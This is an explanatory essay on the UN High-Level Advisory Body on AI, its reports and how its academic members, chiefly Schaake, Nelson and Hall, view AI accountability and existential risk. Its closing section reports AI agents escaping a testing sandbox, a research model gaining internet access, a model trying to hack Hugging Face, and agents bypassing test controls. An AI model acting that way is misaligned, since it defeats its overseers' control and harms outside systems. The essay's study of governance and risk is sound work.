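# European and North American academics on the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI

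## The advisory body and what its report says about risk

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI) on 26 October 2023 to advise on the international governance of AI. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, civil society and universities, and had no power to bind a state or a firm. They published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024.

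Several members were academics from Europe and North America, including these six, whose biographies appear in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Wendy Hall, Regius Professor of Computer Science at the University of Southampton, co-chaired the British government's AI Review of 2017. Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, had earlier served on the European Union's expert group on AI. Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich works on machine learning, particularly how to make dependable decisions from data under uncertainty. Petri Myllymäki, a professor of computer science at the University of Helsinki, directed the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology. Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, had been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where her work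 on AI led to the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". Marietje Schaake, of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, spent ten years in the European Parliament and was one of the body's two co-rapporteurs, the members who reported on its work.

### Selection and procedure

The UN took nominations until 31 August 2023 and received over 2,000. The United Nations' public call, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, let anyone nominate an expert, including themselves, and member states could also nominate people. The Secretary-General formally chose the members. According to a senior UN official's briefing, reported in Henshall's TIME article *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* (2023), the office of his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, picked the group in practice, with input from UNESCO and other UN organisations. Gill also sat on the body, and his office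 housed its small secretariat, which donors funded.

The advisory body has 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Other totals circulate, probably because the terms of reference list 38 members plus a "member Secretary" and because an earlier page, the United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, described a planned body of up to 32.

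Those terms of reference called for two co-chairs and an executive committee that included every stakeholder group. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, who was Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI when the body began its work, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. A first report, due by the end of 2023, was to analyse options for governing AI internationally. A second, due by 31 August 2024, "may provide detailed recommendations" on a new international agency. Under the terms, the body also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and respect national, regional "and industry prerogatives".

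The members met the first deadline in under two months and asked for comments on their work, the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023). In it they set out five guiding principles, including that AI governance should be inclusive and that it should rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. They also listed seven functions that an institution or network would have to perform, but did not propose one. The functions ranged from regular scientific assessment, which they thought the world could set up within a year, to monitoring and enforcement, for which they allowed three years.

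The US government gave the most pointed official reply. In its feedback on the interim report, it called any new UN panel, fund or mechanism premature and asked the body to be more open about the analysis behind its ideas. It also doubted that a scientific panel could work. It argued that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had started from a good deal of agreement among scientists, which AI research lacked, so a similar panel on AI would reflect "the particular intuitions of the selected experts".

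In 2024 the members held three plenary meetings in person, in New York, Geneva and Singapore, and more than a hundred discussions online. They received over 250 written submissions and took part in outside events, including a Royal Society workshop on 28 February. They also ran 18 "deep dives", expert consultations on a single subject, with more than 500 participants, although the annex to the final report lists 19 sessions, on 15 subjects, between 29 March and 24 May. Three sessions were on peace and security, and children, gender, agriculture, data and the future of work each had at least one. No session was devoted to loss of control over AI; the closest was probably the one on open-source models and the direction of the technology.

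### Reading the report as evidence of a member's view

Both reports carry the same notice that the members took part in their personal capacity, that the text represents "a majority consensus", and that readers should not assume any given member endorses every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

Members serve in a "personal capacity", so the membership of Krause and of Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer does not commit ETH Zurich or Microsoft to anything. The phrase "majority consensus" allows for a minority that disagreed on some points, but the final report's seven annexes contain no record of votes, dissents or who drafted what. The report occasionally shows disagreement. One passage on social effects says that "some Advisory Body members", whom it does not name, think AI trained on a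 person's own data and acting as that person's main interlocutor may mark a turning point for human beings.

A sentence in the final report is decent evidence that most of the 39 members found it acceptable, but weak evidence that Hall or Nelson believes it and no evidence that either of them wrote it. This matters because the membership was broad. It included Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Omissions are just as hard to interpret. A member who was very worried about human extinction might have accepted a text that barely mentions it for the sake of the recommendations, or might have argued unsuccessfully for more.

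### The seven recommendations

The members proposed seven new arrangements, most of them light and none with powers of enforcement:

1. An independent international scientific panel on AI would publish a yearly survey of what AI can do and what risks it brings, along with shorter reports on new dangers as they emerge.
2. A policy dialogue would bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year at the UN to compare approaches and, if they choose, to share information about serious AI incidents.
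3. An AI standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems, and would look for gaps.
4. A capacity development network would link training centres around the world and give researchers and officials access to expertise, data and compute (the computing power that it takes to train and run AI models).
5. A global fund for AI would collect money and contributions in kind for countries that cannot otherwise get hold of these things.
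6. A global AI data framework would set common principles for the data on which developers train AI, including where the data come from and who may use them.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, would support the other six.

The first of these is the furthest along. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington.

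### How the report treats risk

In the interim report, the members had tried sorting AI risks by technical flaws such as bias and made-up answers, by misuse and the ways people rely on machines, and by who could be harmed. They settled on the last. They wrote that a complete list of AI risks for all time would be a "fool's errand" because the technology and its uses keep changing.

The final report develops this into a vulnerability-based framing, which classifies risks by the person or thing in danger rather than by the type of danger ("risk to safety"), as conventional lists do. The framing is then used to identify where the harm would fall and who should answer for it. The report groups risks into those affecting individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. Risks to individuals include manipulation, unfair sentencing, lost job opportunities and lethal autonomous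 weapons. Economic risks include concentration of power, dependence on other people's technology, and underuse of AI, because the members counted forgone benefits as a harm. The members worked through the case of children at length. Starting from children rather than from privacy in general leads to proposals like child-specific impact assessments and a right to disengage from addictive technology.

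This is a sensible way to handle harms that fall unevenly, but it is less useful for a danger that would affect everyone at once. The four lists have no separate entry for loss of control over AI systems. The closest item is "loss of human autonomy", which is listed with surveillance and discrimination as a harm to individuals.

The members wrote that the final report "focuses on the near-term opportunities and risks" and that they did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely. The report mentions extinction in a single sentence, which appears in the executive summary and is repeated word for word near the end. In it the members report the views of others, saying they met people in their consultations who were "wary of darker futures, of division and unemployment, and even extinction". A footnote in the summary links to the Statement on AI Risk, a public declaration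 about extinction. The interim report went a bit further. In it the members noted a concern that uncontrollable AI "could pose an existential threat to humanity", while adding that people disagreed about how to assess such threats, and they wrote that nobody could rule out a "rogue AI" escaping control. They did not explain the change of emphasis, beyond saying that they wanted to stay with the near term and with science.

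The body's members were much firmer on weapons. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that should be off limits everywhere, and they considered it essential to draw such lines in war, "including relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously". They held that machines should not make decisions to kill, on legal and moral grounds. They noted that 120 states supported a new treaty on autonomous weapons and urged governments to heed the Secretary-General's call to finish negotiating one by 2026. For AI research, they said only that red lines like the restrictions on human cloning "may one day be needed".

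### The Risk Pulse Check

The members also had survey data from the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, which Gill's office ran at their request from 13 to 25 May 2024. The office invited experts from its own networks and the advisory body's, including people who had taken part in deep dives. It later added others, partly on the recommendation of early respondents, to reach regions that such exercises often miss. In all, 348 experts from 68 countries answered. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale, how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months, both overall and in 14 specific areas.

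Overall, 71% of respondents were concerned or very concerned. Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation and impersonation, ranked highest at 78%. Use of AI by states in armed conflict followed at 75%, then inequality from concentrated control over the technology at 74% and malicious use by criminals or terrorists at 72%. Only two areas fell below half. One was unintended autonomous action by AI systems, for which the survey gave loss of human control and deceptive agents as examples. The other was unintended interaction among several AI systems, such as a flash crash in a market.

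These figures show what people already in touch with the UN's work on AI worried about in May 2024, and in roughly what order. They don't represent the views of AI experts in general. The sample wasn't random, and the response rate is unknown because the published method gives the number of replies but not the number of invitations. The members called the sample "strong, balanced" and global. It was close to balanced by gender, but half the respondents were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States and Canada. 21% were American and 4% were Chinese. Only 127 of the 348 reported technical expertise in training or developing AI. Some invitations went to people the body knew from sessions on subjects such as children and gender, which may have tilted the answers towards social harms.

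The low score for autonomous action needs particular care because the question asked only whether harms would grow in a period that ended in November 2025. An expert who expected AI to slip out of human control in 2035 could truthfully have ticked "not concerned". The Western half of the sample was less worried about autonomous action than everyone else, averaging 2.95 out of 5 against 3.28, one of the larger regional gaps in the survey. The Pulse Check supports the members' choice to put information and war near the top of a short-term agenda, but it provides almost no evidence about existential risk.

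### The decision against an international agency

Henshall reported at the advisory body's launch that its recommendations could decide the form of a future UN agency for AI, and Gill told him that much would depend on political will. Eleven months later the members declined to recommend an agency. Their consultations had shown, they wrote, that the case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far", and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year. The American feedback gives some idea of the resistance they had in mind.

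Two of these reasons are about politics and practicality rather than about the size of the risk, and the members left the question open. If the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated", states might need a stronger institution after all. They named three possible thresholds:

- the prospect that someone will develop uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, a company or a state;
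- signs of "superintelligence", which in their view no AI system of 2024 showed.

In the meantime, the scientific panel could commission research on the question, and the policy dialogue could collect reports of incidents. Governments would decide whether to start a formal process.

The report gives the worry about control some weight only in the chapter on institutions, and the thresholds there are loose. The members gave no test for "uncontrollable" and no measure of superintelligence, and they did not say who would declare that AI had crossed a line, though they did suggest risk thresholds as an early topic for the policy dialogue. They also raised the best objection to their own watch-and-wait approach, writing that because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge "may mean that any response will come too late". Whether the approach is adequate depends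 on how much warning states would have and how long they would then need to build an agency, and the final report estimates neither.

Much of the discussion of what an agency might look like draws on the example of nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rests on a bargain in which states share the benefits of nuclear technology in power, farming and medicine, and in return guarantee that they will not use it for weapons. Inspectors check that states comply, backed by the threat of Security Council action. The members saw the appeal of this model, and pointed out that in both nuclear technology and AI, leading scientists were among those who called hardest for limits.

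The members also thought that AI differs from nuclear energy in several ways. Nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, much of which states control. AI is a vague term that covers a very wide range of uses, and companies as well as states hold its most powerful forms. The members expected AI weapons to be cheap to build and easy to hide, unlike nuclear weapons. An early plan to pool nuclear fuel also failed. For sharing resources, they preferred the example of CERN, the European physics laboratory, though they found limits in that comparison too.

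These points are fair when applied to the use of AI as a weapon, but less convincing when applied to the training of the most advanced models. Elsewhere in the report, the members describe compute as one of the biggest barriers to entry in the field, and say that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get enough. Something so scarce and costly looks more like a material an inspector could count. The members do not make this connection, at least not in their discussion of the IAEA.

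### Seats for technology companies

The most visible criticism of the body's composition concerned its company members. They included Manyika of Google, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. Gizmodo headlined its story *UN Asks Google, Microsoft to Help It Figure Out How Risky AI Is*. Mukherjee's Reuters article, *United Nations creates advisory body to address AI governance*, described the executives as "representing technology companies", although under the body's rules they served in a personal capacity.

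When reporters asked about conflicts of interest at the briefing before the launch, the senior official said that "impartiality will come about organically" from having various interests at the same table. People from companies held only four of the 39 seats, and in the final report the members criticize the concentration of decisions in a few multinational companies and the reliance on voluntary compliance. Still, one of the four was a co-chair, and a mix of interests is no substitute for disclosing them. The terms of reference contain no rule on declaring interests. Members outside the company seats also had commercial ties. Krause, for example, had co-founded LatticeFlow, a firm that works on trustworthy AI. The members had written in the interim report that global AI governance must earn trust, "including by preventing conflicts of interest".

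Civil-society groups had already made the general complaint about an earlier proposal for a UN body on digital governance, in an open letter that Brave New Europe published as *Civil Society Groups Oppose Plans for a Big Tech Dominated Body*. By the time the UN was designing the scientific panel, the demands were more specific. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) called for safeguards against corporate capture and state dominance, and for panel members to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests at nomination and throughout their service.

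## Marietje Schaake and Alondra Nelson on accountability and corporate power

Marietje Schaake and Alondra Nelson came to the advisory body from politics and government rather than computer science. Corporate influence is a central concern in their published work, and both ask who decides how AI develops and who can hold those people to account. Neither denies that AI could do catastrophic damage, but they write much less about it than about discrimination, disinformation and the power of a few firms.

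### Schaake's role on the body

Schaake sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 for Democrats 66, a Dutch liberal party, and worked on technology, trade and foreign affairs, according to a biography from Digital SME, a European association of small technology companies. She served on the advisory body's executive committee and was co-rapporteur with Ian Bremmer, who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. Her own writing and public statements are the best evidence of her views.

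In December 2023, Schaake and three other members of the executive committee, Bremmer, Artigas and James Manyika of Google, published *What Global AI Governance Must Do* to accompany the interim report. They complained that "a handful of CEOs and market actors" in a few countries were driving AI development while most of the world had no say. They noted that some people focus on the end of humanity and others on harm to people now, but didn't choose between the two, a position that people with different views could all accept.

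She gave her own views in an interview with Project Syndicate in March 2024. She said that in meetings about the interim report she had been stressing the UN Charter and the interests of people in the Global South, which she thought technology policy too often ignores. She saw three divisions among governments: the rivalry between the United States and China, the gap between democracies and autocracies, and the gap between countries that can concentrate on regulation and investment and poorer ones that worry more about getting access to AI at all.

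After the final report came out, Bremmer and Schaake wrote in the Taipei Times (2024) that they were pleased to see several of its recommendations in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement UN member states adopted that September. They were most excited about the prospect of spreading AI's benefits. They called AI safety a global public good, but the only "existential threat" from AI they mentioned was to "incumbent governments and companies", and they thought AI should not pose that threat if countries shared it safely and lawfully.

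### Her argument about AI risk

Schaake set out her position most fully in *AI and data risks* (Schaake, 2024), an essay published in April 2024 for UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. She began with the disagreement over AI risk, writing that people had split into entrenched camps over how to assess risk, which risk was most urgent and whom to trust.

She used two public warnings from 2023 as examples. The first was an open letter calling for a pause in AI development so that regulators could set up audits and independent oversight. Almost 34,000 people had signed it by the time she wrote. Two months later, the heads of major AI companies joined what she called "the alarmist brigade" by signing a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She reported that "a number of people" had noticed a contradiction, since signatories such as Elon Musk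 and Sam Altman could have paused work at their own companies but hadn't. She also cited researchers, including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who complained that such warnings treat AI as a force of nature rather than something people make and should answer for.

In the essay, Schaake was unenthusiastic about the letters. She supported the concern that they distract from present harms by citing research on AI systems that discriminate and that help people produce disinformation and child abuse images. But her conclusion differed from Bender and Gebru's. She wrote that experts from many disciplines are worried about AI, and that people who keep defending a public position become unlikely to admit that they have changed their minds. She wanted researchers to stay open to outcomes they had not foreseen.

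Her remedy was a consortium of independent researchers whose results people might trust. They would need data and compute, which in her view private companies "hoard" at the public's expense. Social and behavioural scientists, as well as computer scientists, would need better access to the companies' models. Citing the legal scholar Sonia Katyal, she added that firms use trade secrecy to exclude outsiders, not only to protect themselves from competitors.

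The contradiction is weaker evidence than it looks, because an executive can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and also that a rival will build it anyway, in which case pausing alone may seem pointless. Even executives who are hypocrites can be right about the danger. Their behaviour does suggest a conflict of interest, which is a good reason to have someone else assess the risk. Schaake's proposal therefore works whether or not extinction is likely, though it helps less with forecasting. Researchers with full access can measure how often a model discriminates or deceives today, but they can't determine from this what a model two generations later will do.

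### National law, "The Tech Coup" and the EU code

Most of Schaake's other work is about law. "We didn't need AI to understand that discrimination is illegal," she said in early 2024, in a discussion reported in GZERO Media's *AI regulation means adapting old laws for new tech*. She made the same point about competition rules and national security, where the duties already exist and governments have to enforce them in new circumstances. In a video for GZERO Media, she also urged governments to extend their talks on AI safety to military uses, the subject on which the advisory body took its strictest position.

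In late 2023 Schaake published *The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation* in Foreign Affairs. She argued that governments were trying to agree on international arrangements before they had proper rules at home. The article mentions plenty of activity, including a G7 code of conduct, a British summit at which 28 countries were represented, planned talks between the United States and China on military AI, and the political agreement on the EU's AI Act. Her argument was slightly awkward for a member of a UN body on international governance, which published its interim report at about the same time. The two positions are compatible if the UN supplies shared knowledge and a place to talk while states make the binding rules, which is roughly what she and Bremmer were saying by October 2024.

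In *The Tech Coup: How to Save Democracy from Silicon Valley*, published in September 2024, Schaake argues that democratic governments have let technology companies take over work that used to belong to the state, in areas such as security and critical infrastructure, without making them publicly accountable for it. The argument extends to AI risks of any size. If a model might disrupt an election or help someone build a weapon, a company answerable mainly to its investors should not decide whether the risk is worth taking.

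Schaake then helped write rules for these decisions. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) lists her as chair of Working Group 4. The code sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, can comply with the AI Act. The European Commission described Working Group 4's subject as "governance risk", which in practice meant how companies organise themselves to deal with severe risks. Other groups handled risk assessment, technical safeguards, and transparency and copyright. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned publicly about extinction, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

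The final code of July 2025 contains 40 measures, by the count of the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). Signing it is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding. They took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to follow a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers whose models could cause large-scale harm have the most duties. They must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*. They also promise to make specific people in the company responsible for severe risks and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Every such signatory must assess four dangers, including loss of control over a model.

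Schaake spent months working on the code, a document about severe risks from advanced models, so she probably doesn't consider those risks a distraction. Many people worked on it, though, and chairing a group doesn't mean she wrote any particular clause.

### Nelson and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Nelson is a sociologist who has written books on genetic testing and on the Black Panther Party's health activism. She worked in the Biden White House from 2021 to 2023 and led the creation of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released.

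Nelson and Green (2026), in *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance*, discuss how her team went about it. They started with an article in the magazine Wired that gave readers an email address at the White House, and spent about a year collecting views. Every member of the team kept two hours free on Tuesdays to talk to anyone who asked, including rabbis and high-school students as well as companies and academics. The result has five protections:

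- Automated systems should be safe and effective, so developers should test them before use and keep monitoring them.
- Algorithms should not discriminate, and designers should check for unequal treatment.
- People should have privacy by default and a say in how others use their data.
- People should know when an automated system is helping to make a decision about them, and get an explanation of the outcome.
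- People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a human being who can put a mistake right.

The Blueprint states that it is non-binding and changes no existing statute, and Nelson describes its contents as "guiding principles". She acknowledges that people in AI policy had already made the same points, but thinks it mattered that the White House was now making them, in language the public could use when stuck dealing with an automated system. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI built on the Blueprint, and the Trump administration rescinded the order.

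The first protection could in principle cover a model that might escape human control, but it was written in 2022 with more ordinary failures in mind, such as a hospital system that predicted sepsis poorly.

### Nelson on the advisory body's work

When Nelson joined the UN body, the Institute for Advanced Study's *Alondra Nelson Named to U.N. High-Level Advisory Body on AI* (2023) called her "the United States representative". The notice also said that the Biden administration had nominated her but that she would serve in her personal capacity. Only serving in a personal capacity fits the body's rules. She doesn't seem to have followed a government line. The United States called a new UN panel premature in its feedback on the interim report, but Nelson later recommended the scientific panel in her own name.

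Nelson was one of the speakers who presented the final report at the UN in September 2024, according to GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI*. In a January 2025 talk, published as *Governing AI for Humanity: Reflections from the United Nations AI Advisory Body* (2025), she grouped the risks of AI under three headings: disruption of the labour market; security threats, including bioweapons, fraud and misinformation; and social harm, especially to children. Her list includes a potentially catastrophic risk, bioweapons, but leaves out loss of control.

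Much of the talk was about trust. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said they felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and Nelson argued that people who distrust a technology won't use it enough for its benefits to appear. She preferred the word "governance" to "regulation" because it also covers technical standards and professional norms.

### From Paris to "thick alignment"

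In February 2025 Nelson spoke at a dinner for heads of state during the Paris AI summit. In *Three Fallacies*, Nelson (2025) told them that people mistake efficiency and scale for the purpose of AI, wrongly think safety must come at the expense of progress, and assume AI's benefits will arrive by themselves. As examples of safety and progress going together, she cited catalytic converters, which environmental standards encouraged, and aviation rules, which made flying safer. US Vice President JD Vance, who was at the dinner, told the summit the next day that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

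Nelson was not entirely on the side of the AI safety community either. In *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy*, Hendrix (2025) asked her about the summit, having noted her place on its steering committee. She said the organisers had always meant to turn "slightly away" from a narrow safety frame, and that nobody should have been surprised. She also mentioned a new paper, written with some 30 others, on how independent researchers could find and report flaws in highly capable AI systems. Schaake had asked for something similar in her UNCTAD essay, and many people in AI safety would want it too.

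She made her sharpest remarks about extinction in the conversation with Green. She said that companies and scientists released a product, then told the public that it might kill everyone and that they couldn't stop. She thinks this did a lot to create today's distrust of AI, along with fear about jobs, health care and children. She criticizes how people communicated and who got a say, but does not argue that extinction is unlikely.

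Nelson also criticises technical work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want and value, and calls most of it "thin". A company can test a chatbot, find its answers fairly reliable, and still fail to foresee that lonely teenagers will treat it as a companion, sometimes with fatal results. She argues for "thick alignment", a phrase adapted from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description". Developers would involve social scientists and the public much earlier, and study how people are likely to use a system before it is released. She also wants AI to have something like the research programme on ethical, legal and social questions that accompanied the Human Genome Project.

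Nelson (2026) turned to the power of governments in *The mirage of AI deregulation*, published in *Science*, arguing that the Trump administration was intervening heavily in AI while claiming to deregulate it. At an online event that month, transcribed in Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026), she gave examples: the government had taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, controlled chip exports, decided which researchers got visas and funding, and tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. These measures bypass the public notice, comment period and chance to go to court that ordinary regulation usually involves.

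In a discussion for Foreign Policy, Nelson said that government, not companies like Microsoft or OpenAI, should decide on AI guardrails. But her later work implies that giving the decision to a government is no improvement if officials make it in private.

### Does this underrate the most severe risks?

Schaake and Nelson's combined argument is roughly that AI is already hurting people in ways researchers can document. A few companies control the most powerful systems and much of the evidence about them, and they profit from pressing ahead. In their view, accountability should come first because, without outside scrutiny, nobody can rely on what those companies say about any risk, present or future.

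One can accept every step of this argument and still think it leaves out the worst possibilities. Public comment, audits and lawsuits are slow, and many begin only after someone has been harmed. Slow remedies are tolerable when a mistake can be put right, but useless if it kills everyone. An audit for discrimination may also fail to show whether a model would resist being switched off.

The worry has become harder to dismiss as sales talk. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, warning that developers of the most advanced systems sincerely think AI may kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed with him and estimated the danger at over 10 percent. Because Coxon quit, he can't be accused of warning about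 AI while continuing to build it. But if he is right about what his colleagues believe, Schaake and Nelson have an even stronger case for taking such decisions out of the companies' hands.

Nelson has replied in part by bringing the two camps together. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, which she started in 2023 with colleagues from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, includes people worried about existential risk and people worried about harms today. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) also addresses both concerns, arguing that long-term risks are serious but that talk of superintelligence gets too much attention while highly capable models already need governing.

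Nelson told Green that when a Chinese researcher edited the genes of human embryos, scientists around the world condemned it almost at once because they had spent years discussing the ethics. She counts that as a success, and by the standards of AI it would be. But she also says the years of discussion didn't stop him. Quick agreement afterwards that something was wrong is worth very little when the harm can't be reversed.

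Schaake has replied mostly through her actions. The EU code makes companies look for severe dangers before they release a model, which partly answers the objection. But it also lets signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's supervision, which leaves a lot to the companies by the standard of her UNCTAD essay.

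## Wendy Hall and Virginia Dignum on responsible AI and existential risk

Like Schaake, Wendy Hall and Virginia Dignum don't trust technology companies to describe the future of AI. But both are computer scientists who worked on AI long before ChatGPT, and they argue partly from what they think the technology can do. Both tend to dismiss the more alarming predictions. Hall has been blunter, and some of her claims are specific enough to check against the events of 2026.

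Hall trained as a pure mathematician and has worked on AI for about 40 years. She became known for her work in digital libraries and in web science, which studies the web as a product of both people and machines, according to the University of Southampton's *Dame Wendy Hall appointed President of the British Science Association* (2026). She was the only British expert on the advisory body.

### Hall's work for the advisory body

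In February 2024, Hall and the technology policy consultant Ben Hawes explained the interim report to the public in *Making AI work for everyone* (Hall and Hawes, 2024) and asked people to send comments by 31 March. They thought the body stood out because it had members from Russia and China and was determined to include poorer countries. They said little about risk. Britain had been debating whether to put present harms or long-term dangers first, and they worried that everyone was forgetting the benefits.

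They also hoped that, depending on the comments it received, the body could make detailed recommendations for a new international agency, including a timetable. Seven months later, the members did not recommend an agency. Hall's statement on the final report, published by Responsible AI UK, a British research programme, was more modest. She called existing global efforts "insufficient" and hoped that the report would, at the very least, get people talking. She didn't say whether she had wanted an agency.

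Hall's best-documented work for the body is the workshop she chaired on 28 February 2024. Gill opened it, and Dignum and Petri Myllymäki took part, along with people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Human Rights Watch and several universities. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who is well known for warning that humans could lose control of AI, also attended. Participants discussed four of the interim report's seven functions. The Royal Society's *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance* summarises the discussion, but the society's staff wrote it and did not attribute any points to individuals, so it isn't evidence of what Hall or Dignum thought.

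One criticism concerned the plan to model a scientific panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. AI changes constantly, while evidence about the climate is fairly stable, so a panel that has to build an international consensus may not keep up. The workshop proposed that the UN instead bring together the AI safety institutes that governments were already setting up. The advisory body's members kept the panel but partly addressed the problem of speed by adding shorter reports on new dangers to its yearly survey, although the interim report had suggested assessments as often as every six months.

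The participants also found it unclear what would count as an "AI-specific" incident and what would happen after someone reported one to the UN. A self-driving car crash, for example, could be classed as an AI incident or a traffic accident, and the term might or might not cover near misses, where harm could easily have occurred but didn't. In the final report, the members settled for voluntary sharing through the policy dialogue. A voluntary scheme can work with a vague definition because nobody is penalized for leaving something out. For the same reason, governments can't rely on it to learn about near misses, which companies have strong reasons to keep quiet about. The workshop had suggested anonymous reporting and incentives for companies to disclose near misses involving their most advanced models.

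The summary also warns against building institutions around "current anxieties" and against ruling harder subjects out of scope. Its examples were slow social and environmental harms, not extinction, but the point applies to both. The final report's focus on the near term goes against this advice. But workshop participants also wanted a common vocabulary for AI, and the proposed standards exchange would keep a register of definitions. Many other people sent comments too, so it is hard to say how much the workshop influenced this proposal.

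### Hall on existential risk

Hall's position has changed little since 2023. That year she said in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Dame Wendy Hall FREng FRS* that the media and the government were too preoccupied with the "supposed existential threat" from AI. She would have preferred to use Britain's upcoming AI summit to discuss misinformation, which she considered an immediate danger because elections were approaching. She argued that people should first work on problems they understand and can do something about.

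Hall thought the dangers of AI were exaggerated, but when Meta released its Llama 2 model for anyone to download, she compared this to handing out a template for a nuclear bomb. These views are consistent if her worry is about what people will do with AI rather than what AI will do by itself.

At a Royal Society evening discussion in January 2025, Hall said that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, is "never going to be an existential threat in terms of going rogue" (Hall, 2025, *AI- how we got here*). She said future technology might be, and for that reason she applauded the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. She wanted it to look at Chinese models as well as American ones. The key points printed above her talk are more cautious and rule out only an "immediate" existential threat.

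In the same talk, Hall said that technology companies had overhyped the existential threat and the media had spread it. *AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed the 2023 extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament. Hall also criticised the way Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, warned about the technology when he left Google. She thought he had wanted the freedom to speak, but that his words fed "a dangerous rhetoric", and she said he had since tempered them. In September 2026, however, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

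In a June 2025 interview, *Professor Dame Wendy Hall* (Dallaway, 2025), Hall said that generative AI is "not clever enough to take over" because it learns from biased and often incorrect data and makes things up when it lacks the answer. These flaws are a good reason not to trust a chatbot's answers, but a weaker reason to think it can't do serious damage, since a program that gets many facts wrong may still be good at breaking into computers.

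In April 2026 Hall gave evidence to MPs for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Anthropic had just said that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release. Hall replied that AI companies "cry wolf all the time" and that OpenAI had said the same about an early GPT model in 2019. She allowed that the companies were partly just being careful, but she also saw a great deal of marketing in the warnings, and thought they wanted to sell their products and warn of an existential threat at the same time. A false alarm in 2019 is some evidence about the people who raise alarms, but very little about a model built seven years later.

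Hall told the committee that AI was moving more slowly than the companies claimed and that "we still have time" to learn how to measure whether a system is safe. She wanted Britain to lead a new assurance industry, in which independent specialists would test AI products before release. She called the safety institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, the best of its kind in the world. She also urged the government to back the UN's work on AI governance, which the United States opposed.

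She said in her evidence that there was time, but also that companies could release whatever they liked to the public, which she compared to running an experiment that nobody can undo. If the experiment is irreversible, it matters a great deal whether she is right that there is time.

Hall became president of the British Science Association in September 2026. The British Science Festival listed her as discussing AI's opportunities and risks with Zoe Kleinman of the BBC at *Future AI* on 19 September. The next day, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models.

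### Have AI models gone rogue?

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (2026) said it did so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Fortune reported at the time that AI agents had escaped a "sandbox", a sealed-off testing environment, and that this was OpenAI's second pause.

In another case, an OpenAI model tried to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The UN's new scientific panel said agents had breached safeguards there during a security test, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). When AIhub (2026) asked several computer scientists whether "rogue AI" was a fair description, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University said it was "in some sense". He compared it to the familiar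 experience of a program damaging your files before you can stop it.

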